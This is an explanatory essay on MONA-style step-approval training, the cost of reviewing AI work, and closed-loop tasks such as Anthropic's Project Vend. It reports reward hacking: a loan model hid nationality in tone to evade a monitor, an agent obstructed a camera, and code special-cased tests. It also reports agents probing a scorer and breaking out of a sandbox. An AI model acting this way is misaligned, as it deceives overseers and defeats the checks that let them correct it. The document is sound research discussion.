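The second experiment used invented loan applications. An applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time. The model first had to rewrite the application without mentioning nationality, while a monitor penalised any hint of it. It then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly with almost no penalties, which should have been impossible without nationality. It had learned to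 signal nationality through its tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably but wrote that an English applicant with identical finances needed "careful consideration". When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, the model's score collapsed. The MONA-trained model got about 70% of decisions right, the best possible without nationality, and swapping the labels made no difference.

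The monitor may have contributed less to the hiding than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still signalled nationality only through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before they began training it.

The third was a simulated grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both in. The MONA agent, which looked one step ahead and relied on approval for the rest, pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, they could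 find a planning distance at which the agent did the task without obstructing the camera.

These experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive that otherwise produces cheating. But the researchers built the tasks so that cheating would be easy to see, and the two tasks that used language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about whether MONA can train a system to handle a year of disputed invoices.

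### Keeping results out of the approval

The method requires the overseer to forecast results rather than observe them. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers scored the rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's loan decision. Although the system being trained gained nothing from its own later steps, it learned to signal nationality to the copy.

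Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from roughly the safest to the least safe. For the invoice, they would work like this:

1. The manager imagines collecting the debt herself and approves a step if it would help her do so.
2. The manager estimates how useful the step will be if the system carries on from there.
3. The manager asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on future events.
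4. The manager finishes the case herself, in a realistic simulation or in reality, and scores the step by the result.
5. The system finishes the case in a simulation, and the manager scores the step by the result.
6. The system finishes the case in the real world, and the manager scores the step by the result.

The sixth method is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third method can fail if the forecasters don't reveal everything they know. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it exists.

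In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also rule out scoring steps by working backwards from results. In practice, the boundary isn't sharp, because judges learn from results too. A manager who sees each month which letters led to payment will forecast better the next month, but she may also come to favour a misleading phrase in the system's letters because it seems to work. Training on her estimates is still safer than training on the payments, because she can reject a phrase she recognises as dishonest.

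MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the system sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the researchers had to think of adding it. They advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. If a step is a month-long audit, MONA does not prevent tricks within that month.

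MONA also sacrifices good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have scored it low, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Training on results is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. In business or medicine, an incomprehensible strategy with excellent results could be brilliant or a way of fooling the measure, and people may not be able to tell which. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the loss in performance outweighed the risk.

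### When step scores lead to the best result

In October 2026, Wu, Wang and Yao, in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, stated exactly when training on step rewards leads to the same choices as training on the final result. Let h be everything that has happened in the task so far. The condition is

best actions by step rewards at h ⊆ best actions by final result at h

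for every h. In words, whatever situation the system finds itself in, each action that the step rewards favour most must also be among the best for the final result. Their step rewards add up over the task, while MONA uses only the current score, but the same reasoning applies if the left side means the actions with the highest current score.

The overseer therefore needs to rank the best action first, but doesn't need accurate estimates. In the invoice case, the phone call is worth €6,500 and the mild letter €4,800. A manager who values the call at €5,000 underestimates it by €1,500 but still orders it. If she values it at €4,500, she sends the letter instead and the firm loses €1,700 in expected value. Wu and colleagues warn about scores based only on the latest piece of information. A judge who reads just the customer's last email might approve a seventh written reminder without knowing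 that the customer ignored the first six.

Potential-based shaping, an older technique, adds intermediate rewards in a way that is guaranteed to meet the condition. It rewards each step for raising the estimated value of the current position, and these rewards can't change which actions are best overall. But it still needs the final result as a reward, so it speeds up outcome training instead of replacing it.

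Meeting the condition is desirable only if the final result is the right thing to measure. In the loan experiment, the actions with the best measured results used nationality, so step rewards that met the condition would have taught the system to discriminate. MONA avoided this by breaking the condition. MONA's disadvantage is greatest where the measured result is what people wanted.

### Advice that a client can reject

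If developers train an AI adviser on what happens after it gives advice, it will learn to get its advice accepted, because a rejected plan achieves nothing. Suppose a rejected plan scores 0. Plan A scores 10 if the client follows it, and clients accept it 90% of the time. Plan B scores 12 if the client follows it, and clients accept it 60% of the time. Recommending A scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and recommending B scores 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the system recommends A, although a client who followed B would do better. The system could also hide B's risks. If that raised acceptance to 80%, B's average score would rise to 9.6, although the plan would be no better.

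Drexler's rule scores advice as if the client had accepted it. Under this rule, plan B wins 12 to 10, and hiding its risks doesn't raise its score, because the value of following a plan doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow it. The foresight score already assumes that the client accepts the advice.

The argument needs more care when a client's acceptance is evidence about the client. Suppose an AI advises shops on expansion. Half of the shops are thriving and half are struggling, and only a shop's owner knows which it is. Only thriving shops accept plan C, while every shop accepts plan D.

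| | Value to a thriving shop | Value to a struggling shop | Average among shops that accept | Average if every shop used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 20 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Plan D | 16 | 12 | 14 | 14 |

If developers score each plan by its average among the shops that accept it, plan C scores higher, 20 to 14. But it does so by attracting shops that would do well anyway, and it leaves half the clients with nothing. The system could also raise its score with wording that scares off struggling shops, so it would again have an incentive to manipulate clients. To avoid this, the judge must estimate how well the plan would work for the client using only what is known when the system gives the advice, without treating acceptance as evidence that the client would do well. On that basis, plan D scores higher, 14 to 12.

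But ignoring the clue wastes what the owners know. If the system offers both plans and describes them honestly, thriving shops choose C and struggling ones choose D, which averages 16. This supports Drexler's preference for advisers that offer a choice of plans, because clients can use what they know about themselves and the system doesn't need to predict their choice.

Drexler still expects competition to work against honest advice. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, just as false news often gets the most attention. Similar pressure affects assistants trained on user ratings.

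### Influence on the judge

Scoring advice as if the client had accepted it removes the reason to manipulate the client's decision, but the system still gains by impressing whoever assigns the score. In a small firm, the same manager may receive the advice and score it.

In a 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a system that solves intellectual problems is less dangerous than one that achieves outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". Persuading a judge with an explanation is one such outcome, and the judge's score depends on it.

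Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects training on approval to teach this kind of persuasion. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) examines Karnofsky's version of process supervision, in which people sometimes audit a proposed step before the system carries it out. Byrnes thinks the system would first learn to explain its proposals clearly, but that its explanations would then grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and into outright disinformation where the auditors can't check the facts. Karnofsky answered that making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agreed. Such behaviour can still leave a buyer with useless work, as when GPT-5.5 gave a client an attractive picture of a bathroom it had failed to model.

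A commenter on the MONA post asked whether the method would teach systems to produce steps that look good to judges but accomplish nothing. Shah gave the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The system would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action. This works when mistakes show up at the next step, but a flaw in a bridge design may not show up until there is a crowd on the bridge.

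When a score depends on a judge or a program, a capable system may investigate that scorer directly. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a scored test had acted outside the test, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

A short-sighted objective also doesn't guarantee that the system will acquire a short-sighted goal. Byrnes argues that a system has to form expectations about the future to predict an auditor's opinion, because auditors care about the future. It could then come to prefer some futures over others. Acting on those preferences would usually help it pass the next audit, so training would reinforce them until the system found a situation where acting on them didn't help it pass. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge a similar risk, that a system might use a single step to commit itself to a later course of action even though nothing in the training rewards this.

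### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky also argues that people can't check plans powerful enough to matter, by which he means very ambitious ones. In his dialogue with Ngo, he expected that once a few groups had AI that could become dangerously superhuman, it would spread to too many others within three months to two years. Before then, somebody would have to use it to prevent a catastrophe, with a plan beyond anything people could do unaided.

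Ngo asked whether a system could make great progress in mathematics without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this more plausible, because a computer can check a formal proof even if no person understands it. If proving one hard theorem could save the world, he would make that the priority, but he knew of no such theorem. He thought science was harder. Ngo guessed that this was because people have to understand and judge a scientific solution, and Yudkowsky agreed this was one factor. Another is that a scientist has to think up experiments, which means planning actions for their effects.

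If Yudkowsky is right, a foresight score fails for the most ambitious plans, because a judge who can't follow a plan must either reject it or approve it for how convincing it sounds. But his argument assumes that the useful plans are the ones humans can't understand. Ngo expected people to use the first systems of this kind to create wealth and make scientific advances, and much of that work is easier to check than to do. An engineer can check a footbridge design much faster than produce one. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for new kinds of work and weak for collecting debts or designing ordinary bridges.

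### Whether such training can produce a good researcher

Byrnes raises a problem that applies even to plans people could understand. He compares a system trained this way to an employee who sincerely believes, with every email, that the world will end just before they press Send and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. The employee cares how the email would look to the boss, but not whether anyone replies. Real employees, even lazy ones, have some reason to care about the replies because they expect to meet the boss again next week.

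Byrnes doubts that such a worker could run a project. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor would need a deep understanding of the design to know that. Training can favour the question only if the auditor can tell it apart from thousands or millions of similar proposals that lead nowhere.

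Requests for information are particularly hard to judge. In another of his examples, an AI working on a laser sensor proposes buying a safety standard for $225 because it isn't sure how to calculate the legal limit for a laser pulse. The AI might already know the answer, and the auditor can't tell, so training rewards requests that look as if they would resolve a confusion, whether or not they do.

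He concluded that the loss of ability is "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might never achieve anything significant. But he assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, in roughly the way he thinks human brains do, and he warns that his argument may not apply to language models. Before anyone scores their actions, language models learn a great deal from predicting human text, which includes examples of scientists asking good questions. In the MONA programming experiment, the model wrote good tests although the judge didn't score thoroughness. This is slight evidence that training on approval can leave existing abilities intact, but it doesn't show that such training can build new ones.

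Larger steps would help with the problem of ability. In Karnofsky's version, a system could think unobserved for five hours before proposing one email, provided it had no contact with the outside world during that time. Training on the quality of the email would then improve all five hours of thinking. But the auditor would have to judge the product of five hours' thought without having done the thinking. Byrnes expects that closing this gap would require auditors to come close to redoing the project up to that point.

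## What it costs people to assign, check and combine AI work

When work is divided into deliverables, somebody has to write each assignment, read the result and fit it together with the other pieces. The human time and delay this involves are the integration cost. If an auditor has to redo half a project before judging the next step, the client saves very little. Most deliverables are quicker to judge, but the integration cost still gives firms a reason to make assignments larger and check them less often.

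### Try the AI, review, redo if bad

An appendix to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, estimates how much time an expert saves by letting a model try first. In the simplest version, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. Let H be the time the expert needs without help, R the review time, M the model's own time and w the chance that its work is acceptable. The expected time is

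E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

Suppose a task takes a person seven hours to do (H) and one hour to review (R), ignoring the few minutes the model needs. If the model's chance of success (w) is 50%, trying it once and redoing failures by hand takes 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours on average. If the model always succeeds, the task takes one hour. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than R/H, which is one in seven here. Above that threshold, if each new attempt has the same chance of success, asking the model to try again after a failure takes less time on average than redoing the work by hand. Retrying until the model succeeds takes R/w hours on average, or two hours at 50%.

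The GDPval tasks that experts graded took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than a person, but only 39% of its work was good enough. An expert who tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task if necessary would work 1.12 times as fast as without it, or 1.39 times as fast if they kept retrying the model instead. With GPT-4o, which had a success rate of 12.5%, an expert who tried the model first would have worked more slowly than without it. GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9%, which would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast if the review and model times had stayed the same.

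These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the model. They count its work as a failure whenever an expert preferred the human version, although the most common rating of GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but subpar". The review times also come from graders who were comparing entries, which may take longer than deciding whether to accept one. But experts would still have to review the work if the model succeeded more often. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even perfect work delivered at GPT-5's speed would make these experts at most 3.6 times faster.

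The same limit applies to a longer project. Ten seven-hour tasks, each of which needs the result of the one before, take a person 70 hours. With a perfect model and an hour's review of each task, they take ten hours, so the project can't run more than seven times faster while a person reviews every task. At a 50% success rate it takes 45 hours, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, the speedup is

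1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which stays below 1/s however large k becomes. Review takes a seventh of the original hours, so the limit is seven. If a person also spends half an hour writing each assignment and a quarter of an hour combining each result with the rest, the limit falls to 7/1.75, or four. There is also the wait for a reviewer. If she looks at one piece each morning, the project takes ten working days even if the model finishes each piece overnight.

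### Checking once at the end

A firm can get past this limit by reviewing less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step, have an AI do it and check the result, or let the AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. They call such a run of steps a chain. A chain succeeds only if the AI gets every step right, and the AI repeats the whole chain until it does. If checking the last step takes time t and the AI succeeds at step i with probability q(i), the expected human time is

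t / (q(1) × q(2) × … × q(n))

Checking therefore takes the same amount of time however many steps the chain has, and the only downside of adding a step is a lower chance of success. The table applies this to the ten-task project, assuming each check takes one hour and every task has the same success rate.

| Success rate on each task | Check every task | Check after five and after ten | Check only at the end |
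|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.3 hours | 11.9 hours | 35.4 hours |
| 80% | 12.5 hours | 6.1 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 90% | 11.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 95% | 10.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 1.7 hours |

When the model is 90% reliable on each task, a single check at the end makes the project 24 times faster than doing it by hand, far above the limit of seven. At 70%, the full chain fails too often to be worth running. In this example, the best length for a chain is −1/ln q tasks, where q is the reliability on each task. That is four or five tasks at 80%, nine or ten at 90% and about a hundred at 99%. As models become more reliable, it becomes more efficient to divide work into fewer, larger assignments.

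Chaining can make it faster to give the AI a step that people do better. In an example from Demirer, Horton and colleagues, a person needs 25 units of time for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the third step takes 4 units. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the third to the AI, and the expected total is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the third, the expected total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. The AI usually fails at the second step, but a person who did that step would also have to do or check the first one.

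The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI at all. If the two good steps are next to each other, the firm has the AI do both and checks the work once.

These results depend on a final check that finds every error and takes no longer for ten steps than for one. The authors note that chaining can still save time when longer chains take longer to check, as long as each added step lengthens the final check by less than the time needed to check that step separately. In the ten-task project, suppose the final check takes half an hour for each task it covers, or five hours. At a 95% success rate per task, checking only at the end takes 8.4 hours in total, which is still faster than checking every task. At 90% it takes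 14.3 hours, which is slower. An error in an early task may also not be visible at the end.

In 1992, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how finely people divide their work. A team should add specialists only until the gain from one more equals the extra cost of coordination. Demirer, Horton and colleagues include a similar cost each time one worker hands work to another, but they don't predict that AI will make jobs broader. AI may reduce the cost of hand-offs. A firm could then divide a project among more AI systems than it would among people, with a person looking at the work at fewer points.

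Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI this way. The same study combined data on which job tasks people use AI for with the order of tasks in each job. Steps done by AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and among similar steps, those next to AI steps are more likely to be done by AI. The evidence is observational, and a language model worked out the order of tasks for most occupations, but the same patterns appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

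This argument doesn't show that firms need world-directed objectives, because a chain still ends in a deliverable that a person can judge. It does give firms a reason not to supervise each step. But if developers train a system only on how a person judges the end of a ten-step chain, they bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. MONA removes that incentive by having an overseer score every step, which requires the checking that chaining avoids.

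### What happened when companies produced more

Software companies provide the most detailed evidence because their systems record each change and each review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

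Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase, though AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change over the same months, and their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

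The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by having people review less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

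About half of all pull requests throughout the period received a human approval with no comment. The company therefore avoided the limit on how much work people can review partly by not having a person examine every piece. This had no obvious effect on quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many fixes. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI use, and it had many new projects, while the gain from AI in its older code was small and uncertain.

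Heavy review loads could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The study also reports that one company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

Writing more code also doesn't produce a proportional increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes). But they opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked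 on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

The researchers explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, people and AI would have to work in fixed proportions. For an elasticity of 0.25, their type of model gives

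Y = (aX⁻³ + (1 − a)L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, X is the AI's contribution, L is human effort and a is the weight on the AI's contribution. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, doubling X raises output by 21%. Making X infinite raises it by only 26%. The limit comes from people's share of the work, as in Amdahl's law, although here more AI output does make up for a little human effort.

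The study doesn't time reviews, so it can't show how much of the slowdown comes from checking and how much from other human work, such as deciding what to release. Developers may also have started projects that were never worth releasing. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The added apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

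### Work that moves to somebody else

When one person saves time by using AI, a colleague may have to do extra work. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, use "workslop" for low-effort AI work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% had received workslop in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Respondents said that each item took just under two hours to deal with. The researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

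That figure seems to overstate the damage AI does. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, a member of the research team said that each item took about 20 minutes more than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. The recipient would have spent the other hour and a half or so anyway. If only the extra 20 minutes count, the cost is closer to $30 a month. All of these times are the recipients' own estimates, and people judge such times badly. Experienced programmers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, according to Lijo.

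The same caution applies to surveys of companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty per cent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. This could be because individual gains are lost in checking and combining work, because people overestimate their own gains, or because companies spend the savings on AI subscriptions. The survey doesn't show which.

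### Which work is cheap to check

The formula treats review time, R, as fixed, but it varies greatly between kinds of work. Checking is quick when there is something independent to compare the work with and when each part can pass or fail separately. Omissions are much harder to find, since a reviewer may have to repeat the work to notice them.

| Work | What the check involves | Cost compared with doing the work |
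|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks the steps and a person reads the statement | Very low |
| Brief with figures from company accounts | Look up each figure in the accounts | Low |
| Code with a good set of tests | Run the tests, then read the code to see whether it suits the project | Very low for the tests, moderate for the reading |
| Translated contract | A bilingual reader compares the texts line by line | Moderate |
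| Legal research | Search again for cases that the author missed | High |
| Research paper | Examine the methods and perhaps repeat the analysis | High |
| Strategy for a new market | Reconstruct the reasoning and look for better options | High, and the verdict remains uncertain |

Lijo models how long a sensible person would check. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, r the time to repair it and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an error is above

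κ / (c − r)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it 10 and cleaning up after it 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. A worker whose drafts are wrong 10% of the time should check each for about 12 minutes, until the remaining chance of an error falls to 0.85%. If a better AI is wrong only 1% of the time, less than a minute is enough, but the remaining chance of an error is still 0.85%. So in this model a better AI first makes the work faster, and makes it more accurate only once the AI's error rate falls below the threshold. Anything that speeds up checking, such as links to sources, lowers the threshold, so fewer errors get through.

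### Using AI to check

AI can also direct human reviewers to the work most likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments from SNAP, the American food assistance programme. One method selects cases for human review by risk category, and the other adds cases that an AI flags. Where both methods brought errors below the target, selecting by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined method when checking a flag took 2.5 minutes, and 4.2 times as much when it took ten. These simulated savings shrink if ordinary reviewers are better at correcting errors.

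Replacing human reviewers with AI is risky because the AI may check too little. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts, some with a planted error. When Lijo correctly told it that 30% of the drafts were wrong, no errors got through. When he incorrectly told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. It corrected every error it looked up, so the errors that remained were in figures it hadn't checked. The test covers only one model and one kind of error-checking, but people also check less when they trust a system too much.

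An AI reviewer can also take more time than it saves if quick automatic tests can check the work. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) measured this for changes that restructure software without altering what it does. An AI reviewer added 5.6 seconds to each good change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one by stopping it before the tests. It saved time overall only if more than about 39% of the changes were faulty.

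### Checking a sample

A firm can check a random sample of drafts and trust the rest. If n randomly chosen drafts contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, it needs about 352 drafts without errors. At ten minutes a letter, a collection agency that sends 10,000 letters a year would spend 59 hours checking the sample instead of 1,667 checking every letter. The small firm with twelve overdue invoices a year would need 29 years to produce that many drafts.

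The result applies only to the same system doing the same kind of work, so the firm must start again with a new model or a new type of customer. It is also least useful where errors are rare and very damaging. If a missed error loses the firm 60,000 minutes instead of 600, it needs about 36,000 clean drafts. On GDPval, experts examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional and rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

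### What review adds

Supervisors often check employees' work too, so some review time would be needed even without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the time spent reviewing human work out of their comparison. If the seven-hour task would have had an hour's review anyway, the human version takes eight hours and the AI version one, so the maximum speedup is eightfold instead of sevenfold.

Review can also help clients find out what they want, which is why Drexler counts human involvement as part of the work. A town that sees a draft of its footbridge may realise that the ramp faces the wrong street. Staff lose this benefit if they check only a sample of drafts, because they can't learn from the ones they never see, or if a chain shows them only the finished design. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests on which a colleague wrote something back fell by almost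 half, and those were the reviews most likely to provide this benefit.

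## Tasks that require acting, observing and adapting

A town can learn what it wants from a draft of its footbridge before anyone pours concrete, but a shop has to put a drink on the shelf to learn whether people will pay $4 for it. Work is open loop when the worker follows a plan fixed in advance, and closed loop when the worker changes what to do as results come in. A toaster is open loop because it heats for the time set on the dial, however brown the bread gets, while a thermostat is closed loop because it responds to the temperature of the room.

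Output-directed objectives fit closed-loop work poorly because a judge scores a deliverable at a single moment, while much of the work's value comes from decisions that nobody can make until earlier results arrive.

### What feedback is worth

Suppose a shop can show one of two advertisements to each of 10,000 website visitors. One advertisement persuades 5% of visitors to buy and the other 10%, but nobody knows which is which. If the shop picks one at random and sticks with it, it makes either 500 or 1,000 sales, an average of 750. If it first tries each advertisement on 500 visitors, it makes about 25 + 50 = 75 sales during the test. It then shows the better one to the other 9,000 visitors and makes about 900 more, for a total of about 975.

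More generally, let N be the number of visitors, n the number who see each advertisement in the test, p and q the lower and higher rates of sale, and ε the chance that the worse advertisement happens to win the test. The average number of sales is

n(p + q) + (N − 2n)[q − ε(q − p)]

The first term is the shop's sales during the test, and the second is its sales afterwards. A longer test makes a wrong choice less likely but shows the worse advertisement to more people.

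| Visitors who see each advertisement in the test | Chance of choosing the worse one | Average sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind choice) | 50% | 750 |
| 100 | about 9% | about 950 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 980 |
| 500 | about 0.1% | about 975 |
| 2,000 | almost none | 900 |

An experienced marketer could choose without a test, and a foresight score relies on this kind of judgment. A marketer who picks the better advertisement with probability f averages 500 + 500f sales, so they would have to be right 95% of the time to match the 500-visitor test. Feedback is worth less when the options are nearly equal. If the advertisements sold to 7.4% and 7.6% of visitors, always picking the better one would average only ten more sales than picking at random.

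A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next given everything that has happened so far. A fixed plan is a policy that ignores the results, so the best policy does at least as well on average as the best fixed plan. But this doesn't determine who has to carry out the policy or what to score them on.

### Two deliverables and a manager

The shop can make its 975 sales using an AI system that takes no actions itself and isn't scored on sales. The system first writes a test plan. A manager checks that the groups are large enough and that each visitor is shown an advertisement at random, and then the shop runs the test. The system then writes a recommendation based on the figures, and the manager checks that the figures support it. A judge can score each deliverable as soon as it arrives.

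In this arrangement, the system receives the sales figures only as information. If the judge instead scored the recommendation by the winning advertisement's sales, the system could raise its score by designing a test biased towards one advertisement, for instance by showing it to people who already had something in their baskets.

Working this way takes more of the manager's time as the number of rounds rises. If the two deliverables take her 20 minutes to check and the shop tries a new pair of advertisements every week, she spends about 17 hours a year on them. If the best advertisement changes from hour to hour and the shop runs a round every hour, day and night, she would need 2,920 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. Waiting also loses sales. Suppose 2,000 visitors arrive while the recommendation waits in her inbox, and half of them still see the worse advertisement. The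 shop then makes 925 sales instead of 975.

### Approving steps, inspecting the policy and using a sandbox

When results arrive faster than a manager can handle them, a firm might let a system act on its own and score it on sales. The firm can instead keep the work output-directed in three ways, each with limits.

A person can approve every action before the system takes it, as in MONA, where an overseer scores each step without waiting for its effects. The manager then still has to spend the 2,920 hours. In practice people approve faster and look less closely, as at the software company where people approved about half of the code changes without comment. Approving actions one at a time also makes it easy to miss a pattern. A manager might approve a 25% discount for one regular customer and then for sixty more, each time for a sensible reason, and lose the month's profit.

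Alternatively, the policy itself can be the deliverable. Here the policy is to show each advertisement to 500 visitors, then show whichever sold more to everyone else. The manager could read that in a few seconds, and run it on past records or simulated visitors to see how often it chooses badly. She might notice that it tests only once, so the shop would keep showing the winning advertisement even if people grew tired of it. A better version would keep showing the other advertisement to one visitor in twenty. Once she accepts a policy, ordinary software can apply it every hour without asking her.

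This works well for thermostats and for rules that fit on a page, but less well for a trained neural network, which may contain billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The judge can only test such a policy on examples and hope that they resemble the cases it will handle. Past records also have gaps. If the shop never charged $4 for a drink, nobody can tell from its records how many people would have paid it. And if the policy keeps learning from sales after the manager accepts it, she has approved only a way of learning, and the policy is again being trained on results.

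A firm can also run the loop in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment where actions have no outside effects, and accept only the finished result. Coding agents, for example, may revise a fix and rerun the tests fifty times before a programmer sees anything. The work is closed loop, but the objective, passing the tests, is output-directed. Failures in a sandbox also do almost no harm, while the shop gave up 25 sales to learn which advertisement was better.

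A system can learn from a sandbox only what the designers put into it. A sandbox for code can copy the real environment almost exactly, but even then METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. For advertisements, somebody has to write the simulated visitors, so a test on them would show the shop only the designer's guess about what customers like. A sandbox also has to contain the system, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

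### Project Vend

Running a business requires responding to feedback at different speeds. Customers write at all hours, stock runs out within days, and it can take months to find out whether people want what the shop sells. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an attempt to hand all of this to one AI agent. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic instructed the model to generate profits and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

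The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems and helped run the project, restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing.

Claudius lost money running the shop, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the 25% staff discount, it announced that it would end the discounts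 but brought them back within days. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit.

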